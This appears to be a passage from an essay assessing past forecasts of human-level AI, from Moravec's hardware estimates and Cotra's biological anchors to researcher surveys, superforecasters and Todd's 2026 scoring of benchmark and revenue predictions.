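Armstrong and Sotala also compared newer predictions of human-level AI with 15 whose dates had already passed. They found the two sets similar and took this as a reason to distrust the newer ones. But human-level AI has not arrived yet, so all 15 would have failed however good the other 80 were.

### Moravec's hardware forecasts

Another way to get a date is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs and extend the trend in computer prices until that much is affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for three decades. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

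1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how the forecast changed over the years:

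| When he made it | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Moon landings | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved later partly because his estimate of the computing power needed grew a hundredfold, and partly because nobody would pay for the large projects he had first imagined. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine for about $6 million that exceeded 10¹³ operations a second. That was enough for a human-level mind by Moravec's estimate from the 1980s, but nobody knew how to program one.

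Moravec's figures are for running a mind, and today's systems need far more computing power for training. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, training GPT-3 would have taken about 95 years. Moravec partly foresaw this, as he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. Such a computer would have cut the time to about five weeks. He was therefore good at forecasting hardware, but his dates for human-level AI also assumed that suitable programs would follow.

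### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on the compute needed to train a human-level system. She guessed that amount using several comparisons with biology, or anchors, including the computation in a human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average and forecast that developers would be able to afford that much compute in the 2050s.

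The key quantity was effective compute, the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates Cotra had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. The assumed 2.8 in the first row follows from the other two assumptions.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
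|---|---|---|
| Compute in a training run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The error shifts the date by about ten years, because the total growth needed was about twelve powers of ten. That growth takes 22 years at a constant rate of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

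Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She used a lower rate in her forecast because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a human-level system. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. Her report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

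A later version of the model, using the measured growth rates, gives 2030. So far that date agrees only with other people's current forecasts, so it isn't yet a success, and estimates of algorithmic progress remain very uncertain. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped the original result, and that with a better figure for algorithms Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed, which left Cotra little freedom. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update had moved the forecast earlier through about five other changes. The suspicion can't be proved, but it applies to any model with many adjustable numbers, including those that now give 2030.

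### Gwern Branwen's predictions

Branwen's 2020 essay predicted that scaling would keep working and gave no date for human-level AI. Its claim about loss has held up so far, but its claim about abilities is harder to score. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that, unlike a prediction of falling error rates, a prediction that new abilities will emerge can't be falsified unless it specifies which ones and when.

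In 2022 Branwen made more specific forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and later added notes on the outcomes of many of them. By a rough count of ten such notes, five forecasts came true or mostly did, one was wrong, and four remain open or describe methods that hardly anyone uses in practice. For example, AI began to generate music, as forecast, but nobody has shown that larger vision models stop being fooled by images designed to trick them.

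Branwen's wrong forecast was that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT later that year persuaded them to allow it. Branwen also wrote that automated theorem proving might be "near a phase transition", when AI researchers expected publishable theorems from AI in 2037. This is a good record, but Branwen both wrote the forecasts, often in loose terms, and judged whether they came true.

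### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when AI will reach particular milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the answers of 352 researchers in 2016 with those of about 740 in 2022. The table gives some of the median dates:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
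| Write simple sorting programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The group surveyed in 2016 did well overall, and Alexander counted in 2023 that six of their dates had been too early and six too late. The group surveyed in 2022 gave future dates for AI to master poker and write sorting programs, though it could already do both. ChatGPT came out three months after that survey and reached five more milestones that the 2022 group had expected to take four to ten years.

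Over the six years, the typical forecast date became three years later. That is halfway between never changing the date and always answering "ten years from now," which would have made it six years later. Alexander suspects that many of the researchers choose a number that sounds reasonable rather than working one out. Their answers about human-level AI support this. In 2016, they gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

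Alexander also found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 medians and none later. But none could have been late in 2023, because the earliest median was 2024. A fairer test is to count the milestones reached so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of coming by then. About three of the 32 should have come that early, but eight did. The researchers were therefore too pessimistic, though most of the evidence comes from a single product.

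AI researchers' largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, so the median was about 28 years too late. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict, because solving it takes a new insight and not just more work.

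### Superforecasters, company leaders and Todd

People who are good at forecasting in general have not done much better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. On the tournament's short-term questions, which covered more than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public but no better than simple algorithms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

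Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts were closer but still too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18. He also scored the forecasts that he had made himself as a member of an expert panel. Here are some of his results:

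| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

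Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but he still expected AI to need until 2030 to reach 97%. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. Steady growth in ability could produce a rise this fast. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 goes from 40% to 94% when ability rises by 10.5 points, which takes nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The slope is invented, but the example shows how extending a score in a straight line can produce a very bad forecast even when progress is steady. Todd says he made much the same mistake by not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

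Other collections of forecasts suggest the opposite bias. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described progress so fast that AI takes over AI research in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. Four of the five it had settled by August were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The bias therefore depends on which forecasts are collected, with overestimates among bold public claims and underestimates among the median answers of panels.

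### Whether the next forecast will also be too low

Many of the underestimates of 2025 and 2026 have the same cause, so they are closer to one observation than to dozens. Progress sped up in 2024 with the first reasoning models, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. They were too low on both mathematics and programming because the new trend continued, and would have been too high on both if it had faded.

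The timing of the scoring also matters because Todd published in October, when a forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still prove too high.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd reports that he had corrected for the faster trend by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. If others have done the same, anyone who now raises those forecasts to correct for past errors will count the same evidence twice. Forecasters who were recently surprised by fast progress may even expect it to last longer than it does. Laplace's rule can't show whether forecasts are still too low, because it assumes that forecasters don't change their methods.

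Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Assuming faster progress would have improved forecasts of benchmark scores, but it would have made these economic forecasts worse.

These records mainly test whether progress continues. Panels that expected it to slow were wrong about the past two years, and trend-based forecasts did better when they used the right trend. The records provide much less evidence about how smooth progress is, because a forecast for a single date can be wrong whether progress came steadily or in one leap.

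Whether scaling alone can produce human-level general intelligence remains untested. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. AI researchers were badly wrong about when AI would solve hard mathematics problems, but the survey question was about which methods will be enough, not when. Developers added reasoning training to their methods shortly before the surprising mathematics results, so a researcher could have been wrong about the date by decades and still be right that scaling alone would not suffice.
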